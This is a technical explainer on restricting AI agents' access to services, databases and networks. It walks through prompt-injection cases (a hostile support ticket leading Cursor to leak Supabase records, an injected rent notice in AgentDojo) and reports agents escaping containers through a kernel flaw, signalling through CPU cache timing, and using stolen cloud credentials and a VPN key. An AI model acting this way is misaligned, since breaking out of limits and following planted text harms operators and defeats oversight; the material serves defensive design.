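In these tests, Progent approved every wider policy automatically, which the researchers intended as a worst case. The improvement therefore came from a language model writing good rules, not from the solver's guarantee. The initial policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. Refusing all wider policies brought the rate slightly below 1.0 per cent, and having a person review the initial policy and every wider one brought it to zero.

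*PAuth*, a proposal by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, derives even narrower permissions by treating a user's request as permission for the exact operation it implies. A request to send Bob $100 would permit that transfer, whereas an OAuth token would commonly permit transfers in general. This works well when the request is precise, but a vague one, such as "sort out the rent", leaves the software to guess which operation the user meant.

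### Permissions computed from a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for limiting the permissions of agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack on a person's behalf. The agent starts with no permissions. Once it has a plan, it submits a list of the calls it intends to make. The system calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers those calls and asks the user to grant any that the agent doesn't already have.

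The calculation is less obvious than it sounds, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 available calls. MiniScope sets x(v) to 1 if it selects scope v and to 0 if it doesn't, and then minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of calls it permits. For example, an agent can read a calendar's basic details with a scope for those details alone or with a broader one that also covers events. If the plan requires only the details, the narrow scope costs less. If the plan also requires events, MiniScope compares the broad scope with a combination of narrow ones.

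Counting calls is a crude measure of danger, since a scope with three ways to delete mail scores as less dangerous than one with ten ways to read it. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether more than one set can have the lowest score. If two sets tie, the user can't choose between them by score, and the two plans for the pump report present the same problem.

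The calculation is still more reliable than asking a language model to choose the scopes. The models in the study chose permissions that allowed, on average, up to 2.19 times as many calls as MiniScope's. Zhu and colleagues also found excessive permissions in products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that covered 50 calls when 32 would have been enough. It could also change and delete emails, although its interface described it as read-only. OpenAI may have changed this since the study appeared in December 2025.

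MiniScope relies on the user to make sensible decisions and on the services to describe their scopes correctly, but it doesn't rely on the agent's model. It added 1 to 6 per cent to the time each task took. Zhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't interfere with ordinary tasks, because the agent has every permission its plan requires. They evaluated the size of the permissions, the delay and the demands on the user, so their results don't show how many attacks MiniScope would stop.

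MiniScope would certainly miss some risks. A Slack scope for sending messages usually lets the agent write to anyone in the workspace, so a misled agent could send the intended message to the wrong person. MiniScope also works from the plan as given, so it wouldn't suggest analysing the complaints locally.

MiniScope and Progent could therefore work well together. MiniScope would give the pump agent permission to send mail only if its plan included sending mail, and Progent would restrict the recipient to the contact at the manufacturer.

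### Credential brokers

MiniScope also acts as a credential broker. If the wholesaler used it to send the pump report, the process would go like this:

1. The broker stores the mail account's real credential where the agent can't read it.
2. The agent receives a session token, which identifies its session to the broker. The mail service doesn't accept this token.
3. The agent sends the broker a request to mail the report, along with the session token.
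4. The broker looks up the session's permissions and checks the request against them.
5. If the request passes, the broker adds the real credential and forwards the request to the mail service.
6. The mail service replies to the broker, which returns the result to the agent.

The agent never holds the mail credential, so hostile text can't make the agent reveal it. The design also prevents an agent from submitting a harmless plan, receiving the real credential, and then using it for something else, which a simpler design would allow. If the session token leaks, a thief can use it only through the broker and only until the session ends.

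The agent can still misuse the broker. If its permissions allow mail to any address, a hostile complaint could lead the agent to request a message to an outsider, and the broker would add the credential and send it. This would make the broker a confused deputy. The broker keeps the credential secret, but how well the mail account is protected depends on the rules in step 4.

Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, which ties a user's approval to a standard description of one operation. The service that holds the credential carries out only the operation that matches that description. An agent approved to send a particular report to a particular contact could not use that approval for anything else.

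A broker also puts many credentials in one place, which makes it as attractive a target as an AI gateway. The wholesaler should therefore keep the broker separate from machines that run the agents' code. It should also keep other copies of the credentials out of the agents' reach, since an agent that finds the mail password in an old configuration file can use it without going through the broker.

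### Limits across several calls

Two calls can each be permitted but together produce a forbidden result. Zhou and Zhang give an example that fits the wholesaler. Suppose the employee lets the agent buy one replacement pump for testing. To compare suppliers, the agent delegates the purchase to two other agents and permits each to buy one pump. Both place an order. Each stays within its own limit, but the wholesaler has bought two pumps when the employee allowed only one.

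To prevent this, the agents need a shared budget. Before either agent orders, the system has to check that the budget has a purchase left and reserve it, in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If it checked and reserved separately, both agents could see the last remaining purchase before either reserved it.

Failed connections cause a similar problem. If an agent sends an order and gets no reply, the supplier may or may not have received it. Ordinary software handles this by giving the order a fixed number, so that the supplier can recognise a repeat and ignore it. An agent may instead order from a different supplier, which has no record of that number. The system should therefore keep the purchase reserved until the outcome of the original order is known, although this could delay legitimate work if the supplier never answers.

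Some rules forbid combinations of actions. The wholesaler might let an agent read the full customer file or contact outside services, but not do both in one session. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents, which records each session's history and budgets to reject such combinations. Banning a combination also blocks harmless messages. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks which data a message contains.

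A check on the history works only if the history is complete. An agent that reads the file in one session and contacts the outside service in another could avoid the rule, and so could two agents with one permission each. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining the permissions of all an organisation's agents together at the design stage, to find combinations that need an approval step or narrower permissions.

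Permissions can also last too long. The pump agent needs the database only until it has collected the complaints, but an ordinary token may work for the rest of the day. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping permissions to a minimum over the whole task. An agent can pass every check and still have unnecessary access that hostile text could exploit later. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that cancels an agent's permission as soon as the relevant part of the task ends. The delegations that Ibrahim and Li propose can also expire after a set time, such as ten seconds.

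Expiry times don't help if circumstances change before the time is up. The system in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) numbers each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading agent places an order in a queue under version 41. New evidence then leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software that submits orders rejects it because its version number is out of date. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The method also requires a check at the point where the action takes effect, which an outside service may not offer.

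### When people approve requests

Products differ in how often they ask for approval. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude asked for approval of every call when users connected their own tool servers, while OpenAI's Codex asked only for riskier actions, such as network access. The ready-made connectors for ChatGPT and Claude asked once, at the start. Agents that people build themselves often have no approval step.

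Approval helps most when the person knows something that the software doesn't, for example that the manufacturer's contact has left or that a customer never agreed to share a complaint. The request also has to be specific enough to judge. An employee can judge an email much better when the request names the recipient and shows the text than when it only reads "Allow the agent to send mail?"

Human review stopped every attack in Progent's AgentDojo test, but someone reviewing policies for a security experiment is probably more careful than a busy employee. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues thought that even a person would struggle to identify these without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

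People who see too many permission requests may start to approve them by habit. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite earlier research that linked reliance on user confirmation to fatigue and excessive permissions. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that agent software often made users choose between giving it unrestricted access to their files and dealing with constant requests for approval.

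There is less direct evidence about how people respond to agents' requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with several types of user, and MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the type of user. The simulation counts these requests, but it can't show whether a real person would read them. One simulated user always chose "Always allow" and received no more requests after the first few, so a low number of requests can mean that the user has given up control.

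An operator can reduce the number of approval requests without granting every permission at once. Only 6 per cent of Progent's policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, because the rest did not widen the agent's permissions. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that belong to one decision and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. They also want each request to include an explanation of what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive plan exists.

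### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review every action without getting tired. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI checked afterwards. But a reviewing model can make the same mistakes as the agent, and hostile text can mislead it if it reads the same material as the agent. Progent reduces the risk from hostile text by having a model decide whether a policy needs changing before that model sees the latest tool output.

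Model reviewers can also be inconsistent. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that decide which calls an agent may make, including Progent, CaMeL and the Auto mode in Claude Code. The amount of unnecessary access depended partly on which model made the decisions, and it changed when the researchers asked the same questions again.

Having an AI model review an agent's calls is a useful addition to fixed limits but a poor replacement for them. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that applies the user's standing rules first and passes any calls those rules don't approve to an AI assistant, which can then ask the user. This saves the user's attention for uncertain cases, but it depends on the assistant recognising when it is uncertain.

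### Do benchmarks measure what an agent could have done?

Most tests of these systems count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. Zhou and Zhang object that an ordinary run can leave excessive permissions unused, so an agent with far too much access can still get a perfect score. They want benchmarks to measure both what the agent did and which unauthorised actions remained possible.

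*Ajar* uses one of AgentDojo's banking tasks to show how a perfect score can arise. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing a standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool. If the agent ignores the instruction, the benchmark records a completed task and a failed attack, even if the security system would have allowed the redirection.

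The tool that Sharma and colleagues built asks the security system about calls that the agent never made. It takes the benchmark's own solution to each task, stops at each step, and offers a set of possible next calls. Some are necessary for the task and others are excessive. It gives excessive calls a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, according to whether their effects are reversible and whether they affect other people or money. It then calculates

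leakage = total weight of the excessive calls allowed ÷ total weight of the excessive calls offered

Suppose an agent can make three calls that its task doesn't need: checking the balance (weight 1), reading the wrong file (1) and paying an unknown account (27). Leakage is the weighted share of these calls that a system allows. A system that blocks only the payment has a leakage of 2/29, or about 7 per cent. If it allows the payment and blocks the other two calls, its leakage is 27/29, or about 93 per cent. A separate score measures the share of necessary calls that the system allows, since a system could otherwise get a perfect leakage score by blocking everything.

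The results support Zhou and Zhang's objection. Two of the five systems had almost the same leakage, but the one with slightly less completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Another system kept its leakage down partly by refusing calls that the agent was entitled to make. Neither the share of successful attacks nor the share of completed tasks would have shown how much access each system left open.

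The method starts from one solution to each task, so it may count a call as excessive when a different but equally acceptable plan would require it. The researchers reduce this problem by scoring some optional calls separately. Zhou and Zhang propose instead to specify which effects are allowed and accept any plan that stays within them. They would also introduce lost replies, simultaneous purchases and withdrawn permissions during the test. Their benchmark would take more work to build, because somebody would have to define each task's limits independently of its solution.

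Attack counts also omit excessive actions that no attacker caused. Rashidi cites a study in which agents given realistic instructions took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in the review addressed this behaviour. The wholesaler could start with a simple version of Ajar's test for its own agents. It could send its permission system requests to read an unrelated customer's record, message an unknown address and place a second pump order, then check which requests the system allows.

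## How can a database be opened to agents without exposing all of it?

Most business databases accept requests in SQL, a language in which one short statement can read, change or delete every record in a table. An agent that writes SQL can answer questions nobody planned for, but it can also do as much damage as its database account permits. The choice of account is therefore one of the most important decisions about the connection.

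### Three ways to connect an agent

Suppose the wholesaler wants an agent to answer employees' questions about complaints. It could let the agent write its own SQL and run it under a powerful account, such as an administrator's. This is quick to set up because nothing ever fails for lack of permission. It could let the agent write its own SQL but run it under the account of the employee who asked. Or a developer could write a set of fixed queries in advance, with gaps for the values that vary:

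```sql
SELECT id, fault FROM complaints
WHERE product = $1 AND reported >= $2;
```

The agent chooses one of these queries and fills its two gaps, called parameters, with a product and a date. The database treats whatever the agent supplies as a value, so it does not run text that looks like a command.

| Design | If the agent makes a mistake | If hostile text misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own SQL, powerful account | It can damage or delete any table | An outsider can reach everything in the database |
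| Own SQL, user's account | It can damage whatever the employee may change | An outsider can reach whatever the employee may read or change |
| Fixed queries | It can choose the wrong query or the wrong value | An outsider can reach whatever the queries return for any value the agent may supply |

Fixed queries can still expose too much data if the agent can choose every value. A query that fetches orders by customer number will fetch any customer's orders, so a misled agent could retrieve them all by trying one number after another. In the support inbox, the surrounding software should take the customer number from the ticket's registered sender, so the agent never chooses it.

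Running the agent under the employee's account lets the wholesaler reuse permissions it has already set, but it has the drawbacks of any shared login. The wholesaler can avoid most of these drawbacks by giving the agent a separate account that can read the same data as the employee but can't change anything.

The main disadvantage of fixed queries is that somebody has to write each one. If nobody has written a query that compares faults by month, the agent can't make the comparison. Fixed queries suit an agent that serves customers or reads strangers' messages, while an analyst's agent may need to write its own SQL under a restricted account. Fixed queries should also run under a restricted account, in case a developer forgets a condition in one of them.

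### Row-level security

Ordinary database permissions apply to whole tables or columns. To give each agent only its own user's records, the database also needs a rule about rows. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, provides this through row-level security, which adds a condition to every query on a table. Suppose the complaints table has four rows:

| id | customer | handler | refund |
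|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hill Farm | amira | 120 |
| 2 | Port Hotel | ben | 80 |
| 3 | Lake School | amira | 45 |
| 4 | City Pool | ben | 300 |

An administrator turns row-level security on and creates a policy:

```sql
ALTER TABLE complaints ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_complaints ON complaints
  USING (handler = current_user);
```

The policy lets an account read a row only if the row's handler matches the account's name. Amira and Ben both have ordinary permission to read the table. If Amira's agent uses her account to request all complaints, it gets rows 1 and 3, while Ben's agent, using his account, gets rows 2 and 4. Totals include only the rows each account can read, so the refunds add up to 165 for Amira and 380 for Ben. If hostile text leads Amira's agent to request Ben's complaints, the agent gets no rows.

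PostgreSQL doesn't apply the policy to superusers, to accounts with the BYPASSRLS attribute or, by default, to the table's owner. An agent that runs the same query under one of these accounts gets all four rows and a total of 545, with no warning that the policy wasn't applied.

Administrators can also weaken the protection by accident. The policy restricts only rows, so hiding the refund column from an agent requires a separate column permission. If a table has several ordinary policies, PostgreSQL shows a row that satisfies any one of them, so a broad policy added later can undo a narrow one. Many web applications use one database account for all their users and record the current user's name in a session setting, which the policy checks. An agent that writes its own SQL may be able to change that setting, so the policy should rely on something the agent can't alter, such as its database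 login.

### The Supabase case

Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, publishes an MCP server that lets agents use them. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated how a customer's message could make an agent with this connection expose private records. In the scenario that Willison (2025) describes, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through the service_role account, which is exempt from row-level security. One ticket contains text that Cursor may treat as instructions, which could lead it to copy private records into a field that the ticket's author can see.

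This was a demonstration, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reportedly suffered a leak this way. The company also disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, but accepted that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The database followed its rules, including the one that exempts the service_role account. The mistake was using that account for an agent that would read strangers' messages.

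By September 2025, Supabase let customers give an agent read-only access, restrict it to one project, and limit which groups of tools it could use. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings to the model to ignore any commands in the results, and had experimented with using models to look for dangerous content. These last two measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, so Supabase advised customers never to connect agents directly to production data, and to use a development database, a separate branch or anonymised records instead.

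The company was also planning access tokens with narrower scopes and a server that would apply each customer's existing permissions and row policies. Applying the row policies would address the cause most directly. Read-only mode would have blocked the route in the demonstration, where the agent had to write the stolen data into the database, but a read-only agent can still leak data through any other tool that sends messages. The advice to avoid production data is sound but hard for some customers to follow because, as the company observed, many people who build software with AI assistants work alone and have only a production database.

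### Why an instruction in the prompt is not access control

Adding "show only this customer's data" to an agent's prompt does not limit what its database account can read, because the database receives only the query, not the prompt. If the account has permission to read every customer's data, the database returns any data the query selects. The restriction then depends on the model writing a suitable query every time, even after it has read hostile text.

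A February 2026 audit found this weakness in a published skill for using Supabase. The skill told the agent to ask the user for confirmation and to include a condition limiting which rows a statement affects, but its SQL tool would run any command. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *mcp-supabase* (2026) rated this high risk because the rules existed only as natural-language instructions to the model.

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) measured how often models obey stated permissions when nobody is attacking them. It added job roles and permissions to three existing tests of text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a query. A language model proposed the roles, and at least three of four human reviewers had to approve each database's set. The resulting benchmark has 21,502 combinations of a question and a role across 53 databases. For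 each combination, the model being tested received the question, the role and a list of that role's permitted tables, columns and operations, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

This table shows the share of all cases in which a model broke the policy. Spider is the simplest of the three tests, BIRD uses larger real-world databases, and LiveSQLBench imitates work inside companies and includes changes to data.

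| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The correct response was to refuse in 47 per cent of the combinations from Spider, 65 per cent from BIRD and 76 per cent from LiveSQLBench. The Snowflake model, built for text-to-SQL, broke the policy about as often as a model that never refused. GPT-5 broke it much less often, but on LiveSQLBench it wrote a correct and permitted query for only 29 per cent of the questions it was allowed to answer.

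The violation rates overstate how much data would leak, because they include cases where a model used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. Such an answer may mislead the user, but it discloses nothing forbidden. These cases make up almost two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD. The model tried to read a forbidden column in about 4.5 per cent of all cases, which is still far too often for a company to rely on the model alone. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

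Hiding the forbidden columns from the model had mixed results. A coding version of DeepSeek V3.2 broke the policy in 40 per cent of BIRD cases, down from 50 per cent. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 13 to 27 per cent, and it tried to use real but forbidden columns about twice as often, presumably by guessing their names. Additional training on permissions cut a Llama-based model's violations on Spider from 50 to 6 per cent, but the trained model wrongly refused a permitted request in 20 per cent of all cases.

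Fei and Yang also ran a small test of row-level rules, using 298 cases from five databases. GPT-5 broke the policy in 2.2 per cent of cases and wrongly refused in 9.2 per cent.

A second model can check each query before it runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four older models on versions of the Spider and BIRD benchmarks that had four levels of access. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the query and checked permissions in one step, it caught 71 per cent of the Spider requests it should have refused. A separate checking step raised this to 86 per cent, and from 76 to 95 per cent on BIRD. The separate step improved all four models' overall refusal scores when their prompts contained no worked examples, but it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score when they did.

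In both studies, an ordinary program worked out the right answers by comparing the tables and columns in a query with the role's permissions. A database can make the same comparison every time it runs a query, so a company has little reason to give this job to a model. Telling the model about the permissions can still be useful, because the agent can then explain a refusal, or look for a permitted way to answer, before the database rejects its query.

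### Permitted answers that reveal a protected value

Permissions determine which data a query may use, but they don't limit what someone can work out by combining answers. Suppose the personnel department lets an agent request salary totals but not individual salaries. The agent asks for the total of one team's ten salaries and gets 620,000, then asks for the total without the newest employee and gets 558,000. The difference, 62,000, is that employee's salary, although both queries were permitted.

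*SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on protecting privacy in systems that query databases in plain language, calls this aggregation inference. An agent can do it without bad intent. If a manager asks it to explain a rise in costs, it might compare the two totals and print the salary in its report.

Yes-or-no questions can have the same effect. If only one person has a certain job title, an agent could ask how many people with that title earn more than 64,000, then choose the next threshold based on the answer. Seventeen such questions are enough to find any whole-number salary below 131,072. A salary can also be calculated from other columns, such as hourly wage and hours worked. Fei and Yang left this kind of leak out of their benchmark.

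People could always do this by hand, but an agent can send hundreds of queries in a few minutes. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) warns that conventional access control may miss leakage that builds up across an agent's queries. Database designers have several standard remedies, each with a cost:

- A minimum group size makes the database refuse totals for fewer than, say, five people. It is cheap to apply, but it would allow both queries in the salary example, which covered ten people and nine.
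- A limit on overlap would refuse the nine-person total because it covers almost the same people as the first. The system has to remember earlier queries, including those from colleagues who might share their answers, and over time it refuses more and more harmless questions. A refusal can itself reveal something if it depends on the protected data.
- Fixed reports give everybody the same set of totals, which the personnel department can check once for revealing combinations. The agent then can't ask for a new breakdown.
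- Random noise makes each total slightly wrong, so that subtracting one from another no longer gives an exact salary.

The best-developed way to add noise is differential privacy. It requires that, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in whether they include one person, and any set S of possible answers,

P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(answer from D′ is in S)

A small ε means one person's presence hardly changes the likely answers. For a total, a common method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and centred on zero, with a scale of Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest amount one person can add to the total. If the database caps salaries at 100,000 and ε is 1, the average error is 100,000. That makes a total of 620,000 for ten people useless, but it is less than 0.02 per cent of a total of 620 million for 10,000 people.

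Each further answer weakens the protection, because the values of ε for separate answers add up. The company has to set a limit on their sum and stop answering when the agent reaches it. Otherwise, the agent could ask for the same total many times and average out the noise.

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) sets a budget for data instead of noise. It counts the distinct pieces of data behind all the answers in one approved task, including answers to agents that the first agent delegates work to. Repeating a query uses none of this budget. In one test, Wu ran a scripted series of 100 queries, some of which depended on earlier answers. PostgreSQL's row-level security allowed all 100 because it isn't designed to limit the total data released. With budgets set at about 70 per cent of what the series needed, FactGate answered 36 queries and refused the next.

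Queries through FactGate took 22 to 144 times as long as direct ones. The system also works from fixed copies of the data and accepted only 22 of 40 new queries written by language models. It does not prevent inference either. Wu calculates that an agent could find a 64-bit value with 64 yes-or-no questions within the default budget. Such a budget is therefore better at stopping an agent from gradually collecting a whole table than at protecting a single value, such as one salary. Wu, the paper's only author, ran all the measurements on one laptop-class machine, so the results need independent confirmation.

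### Copies that outlive the permission

A database can apply its access rules only to queries that reach it, but agents often work from copies of its data. Many companies build a search index, which splits documents and records into passages and finds those closest in meaning to a question. A cache stores recent answers for reuse. Some agents also have a memory, where they keep notes from one session to the next.

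Suppose Amira changes jobs and an administrator reassigns her complaints to Ben. The row policy immediately hides them from her account, but the index may still contain the complaints' text, the cache may hold last week's answer, and her agent's memory may include a note that Hill Farm received a refund of 120. Zhou and Zhang warn that a cached result can remain after a user loses access to its source.

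An operator can filter out passages a user isn't allowed to read either before or after searching the index. Suppose Amira may read only three of the ten passages closest to her question. If the software filters after the search, she gets only those three, even if the index holds other permitted passages that ranked eleventh or lower. The search has also retrieved the other seven, so they may appear in logs, and a fault in the filter could send them to the model.

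If the software filters before retrieval, it searches only the passages that Amira may read and returns the best ten. This requires the index to store permissions with each passage. These permissions are also a copy, so if the index updates them once a night, Amira keeps her old access until the next update. An operator can combine the two methods by filtering first and then checking the ten passages against the source's current permissions. This makes each search slower, but it gives Amira relevant results without relying only on last night's permissions. Both checks have to happen before the text reaches the model, because telling the model to ignore certain passages doesn't guarantee that it will.

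A cache should likewise match answers to who is asking and what that person may currently see, as well as to the wording of the question. If it used the wording alone, Ben could ask for "the total refunds on my complaints" and receive Amira's figure of 165. With the extra checks, the cache will find fewer answers to reuse.

An agent's memory is harder to control because one note may combine several sources. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju, 2026) proposes controlling access to memories column by column, according to the data each memory derives from. A note based on complaints and salaries would take on the restrictions of both, as with labels in information-flow control. The system has to record the sources when the agent writes the note, since they may be impossible to reconstruct later. After deleting a customer's data from the database, an operator could use the same record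 to find the notes based on it. The proposal is recent and comes from an independent researcher, so companies have little evidence yet of how well it would work in practice.

### Letting an agent write

An agent's mistakes when writing to a database can destroy data as well as disclose it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as flagging an entry.

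Many agents need no write access. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL agent with a filter that blocks statements such as insert, update, delete and drop. Lists of forbidden commands often have gaps, and this one doesn't mention GRANT, which changes permissions. In PostgreSQL, a statement that appears only to read can also call a stored function that changes data. An account with only read permission is safer because the database checks the operation rather than the wording of the statement. The administrator must also prevent the account from calling functions that run with their owner's rights.

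An agent that has to write data can do so through a separate account. The wholesaler might let this account change a complaint's status but not its refund, and let only people change the database's structure. The row policy shown earlier also covers changes, so an agent using Amira's account couldn't alter Ben's complaints or assign one of hers to him.

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose an agent intends to close 12 complaints but omits the condition that identifies them, so its statement affects 4,000. The software around the agent can run the statement inside a transaction, count the affected rows and undo everything if the number exceeds a limit. The software has to decide whether to undo the changes, because an agent that controls the transaction could confirm its own mistake. The limit won't catch an agent that closes the wrong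 12 complaints, and undoing the transaction won't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

An open transaction can block other people's work, so it isn't suitable for a change that may wait hours for approval. The agent can instead write its proposed changes to a separate table, and a person or program with a different account can apply them from there. Each proposal should include both the old and new values, so that the person or program can reject it if somebody has edited the record in the meantime. Staging changes this way delays every change and gives employees more approval requests to read, so it makes most sense for changes that are large or hard to reverse.

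Backups are the last resort, because restoring the whole database to an earlier time removes everyone else's work since then along with the agent's mistake. If the database keeps a continuous log of changes, an operator can restore a copy to the moment before the mistake and transfer only the damaged records back. The agent's accounts should have no access to the backups, or one bad command could destroy both the data and the backups.

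## How can a network contain an agent that has broken its limits?

An agent with a restricted database account can still do harm if it takes control of the machine it runs on, finds another program's password there and uses it elsewhere. The agent's permissions then matter less than which systems the machine can contact and which credentials those systems accept. An operator can study this in advance by drawing the network as a graph.

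### Counting what an agent can reach

A graph is a set of points joined by links. Here, each point is a system, and a link from system X to system Y means that an intruder who controls X can also get into Y. For that, the network has to allow the connection, and the intruder needs a credential that Y accepts, if Y requires one.

Suppose the wholesaler has six systems, with these links between them:

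| From | To | Why the link works |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine | Complaints database | The agent has a service account there |
| Agent's machine | Billing system | The same service account works there too |
| Agent's machine | Package store | The agent has a login for installing software |
| Package store | Billing system | The billing system installs any update that the store sends |
| Billing system | Backup server | The billing system keeps the backup server's password in a file |
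| Backup server | Reviewing agent's machine | The backup server has a login for copying the machine's files |

A defender can find what an intruder on the agent's machine can reach by listing the systems that machine links to, then adding the systems those link to, until no new ones appear. The agent's machine links to the database, the billing system and the package store. The billing system links to the backup server, which links to the reviewing agent's machine. The intruder can therefore reach all five other systems within three steps.

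The wholesaler could remove two of these links. It could replace the agent's shared credential with an account that works only on the complaints database. It could also block connections from the package store to the billing system and have an administrator install the updates by hand.

| Change | Systems added in step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
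| Separate account only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Store's route blocked only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If an administrator makes only one of these changes, the intruder can still reach all five systems, because the other route to the billing system remains. The administrator might then conclude that the change was useless. Making both changes limits the intruder to the complaints database and the package store.

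The count makes the worst-case assumption that anyone who can log in to a system can take it over. A login for installing packages shouldn't give anyone control of the store, but OpenAI's agents gained that control in July by exploiting flaws. The count also treats every system as equally important and includes only the links that somebody has thought of. For example, an employee who pastes the billing password into a complaint record creates a link that the count misses.

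For these reasons, the method is better for comparing two designs than for proving that one is safe. The method also helps identify systems that many routes pass through. In the example, an intruder can get beyond the database and the store only through the billing system, so the wholesaler should protect that system first.

### Four layers, from the agent outwards

Agents often run in containers, which share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape from its container into the host. OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents escaped from one of the package store's containers by adapting a publicly known kernel flaw. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over this kernel still needs a flaw in the software that manages the virtual machines to reach the host.

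Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test that plants known weaknesses in containers, such as excessive privileges and configuration errors. Capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses. The result shows how dangerous a badly configured container is, but not how often a model could escape from a well-maintained one.

Virtual machines on the same computer share its processor. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents on separate virtual machines used timing effects in the processor to exchange test secrets without a network connection, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. The technique did not give either agent control of the other's machine. An operator that needs to prevent all contact between two agents would have to run them on separate computers.

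Segmentation limits how far an intruder gets after leaving the virtual machine. It divides a network into parts and allows only listed connections between them. On the wholesaler's network, it would remove the link from the package store to the billing system. For agents, dividing the network by task often makes sense, so that two unrelated runs have no common place to leave files or messages. Shared services are the hard part, since backup servers, package stores and login systems need to connect to almost everything.

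Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. Under a default-deny rule, the network blocks every outbound connection except those to approved destinations. As with commands, listing what is permitted is safer than listing what is forbidden. But an agent can still send data out through an approved site if anyone can post to it, such as a code-sharing site.

An operator can partly solve this by controlling individual requests as well as addresses. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a system for agents that use a web browser. It applies its rules to web requests because an agent can't change anything on a website without sending one. An operator could use this approach to let an agent read a site but not post to it. This reduces leaks but doesn't rule them out, because even a request to read a page can carry data in its URL.

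These rules have to be kept somewhere the agent can't change them. Firewall settings on the agent's own machine are useless once the agent controls that machine. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked an agent that had taken over its whole virtual machine, which suggests the agent could not change them from inside that machine.

Later that month, agents used stolen credentials for OpenAI's cloud services to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. OpenAI says this may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. A credential that can change the network can undo both segmentation and egress control, so no workload should have access to such a credential.

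### Zero trust

Many companies have traditionally treated their internal network as safe, so a machine inside it could contact most of the others with few checks. The zero trust approach gives no request special treatment based on where it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST Special Publication 800-207, sets out this approach. One of its central ideas is the implicit trust zone, which Training Camp, a security training company, describes as an area where systems trust users and programs by default after an initial check. The smaller these zones are, the less an intruder gains by entering one.

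The design separates two jobs. NETSCOUT's *Interpreting NIST SP 800-207* describes a policy decision point, which decides whether to grant access, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), a draft guide, lists what the decision takes into account. If the wholesaler's package store tried to send an update to the billing system, the process might go like this:

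1. The enforcement point, placed in front of the billing system, holds the connection and passes the details to the decision point.
2. The decision point checks the store's identity and role, the condition of its machine and the sensitivity of the billing system.
3. If the policy allows the update, the enforcement point opens a protected session.
4. The decision point continues to assess the risk and can withdraw access, for example if the store's machine shows signs of an intrusion.

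Zero trust would have weakened one part of the attack on Hugging Face, where agents used a stolen VPN key to get past network-level protections around private code. Being on the internal network would not have helped them, although they might still have had a credential that the code repositories accepted.

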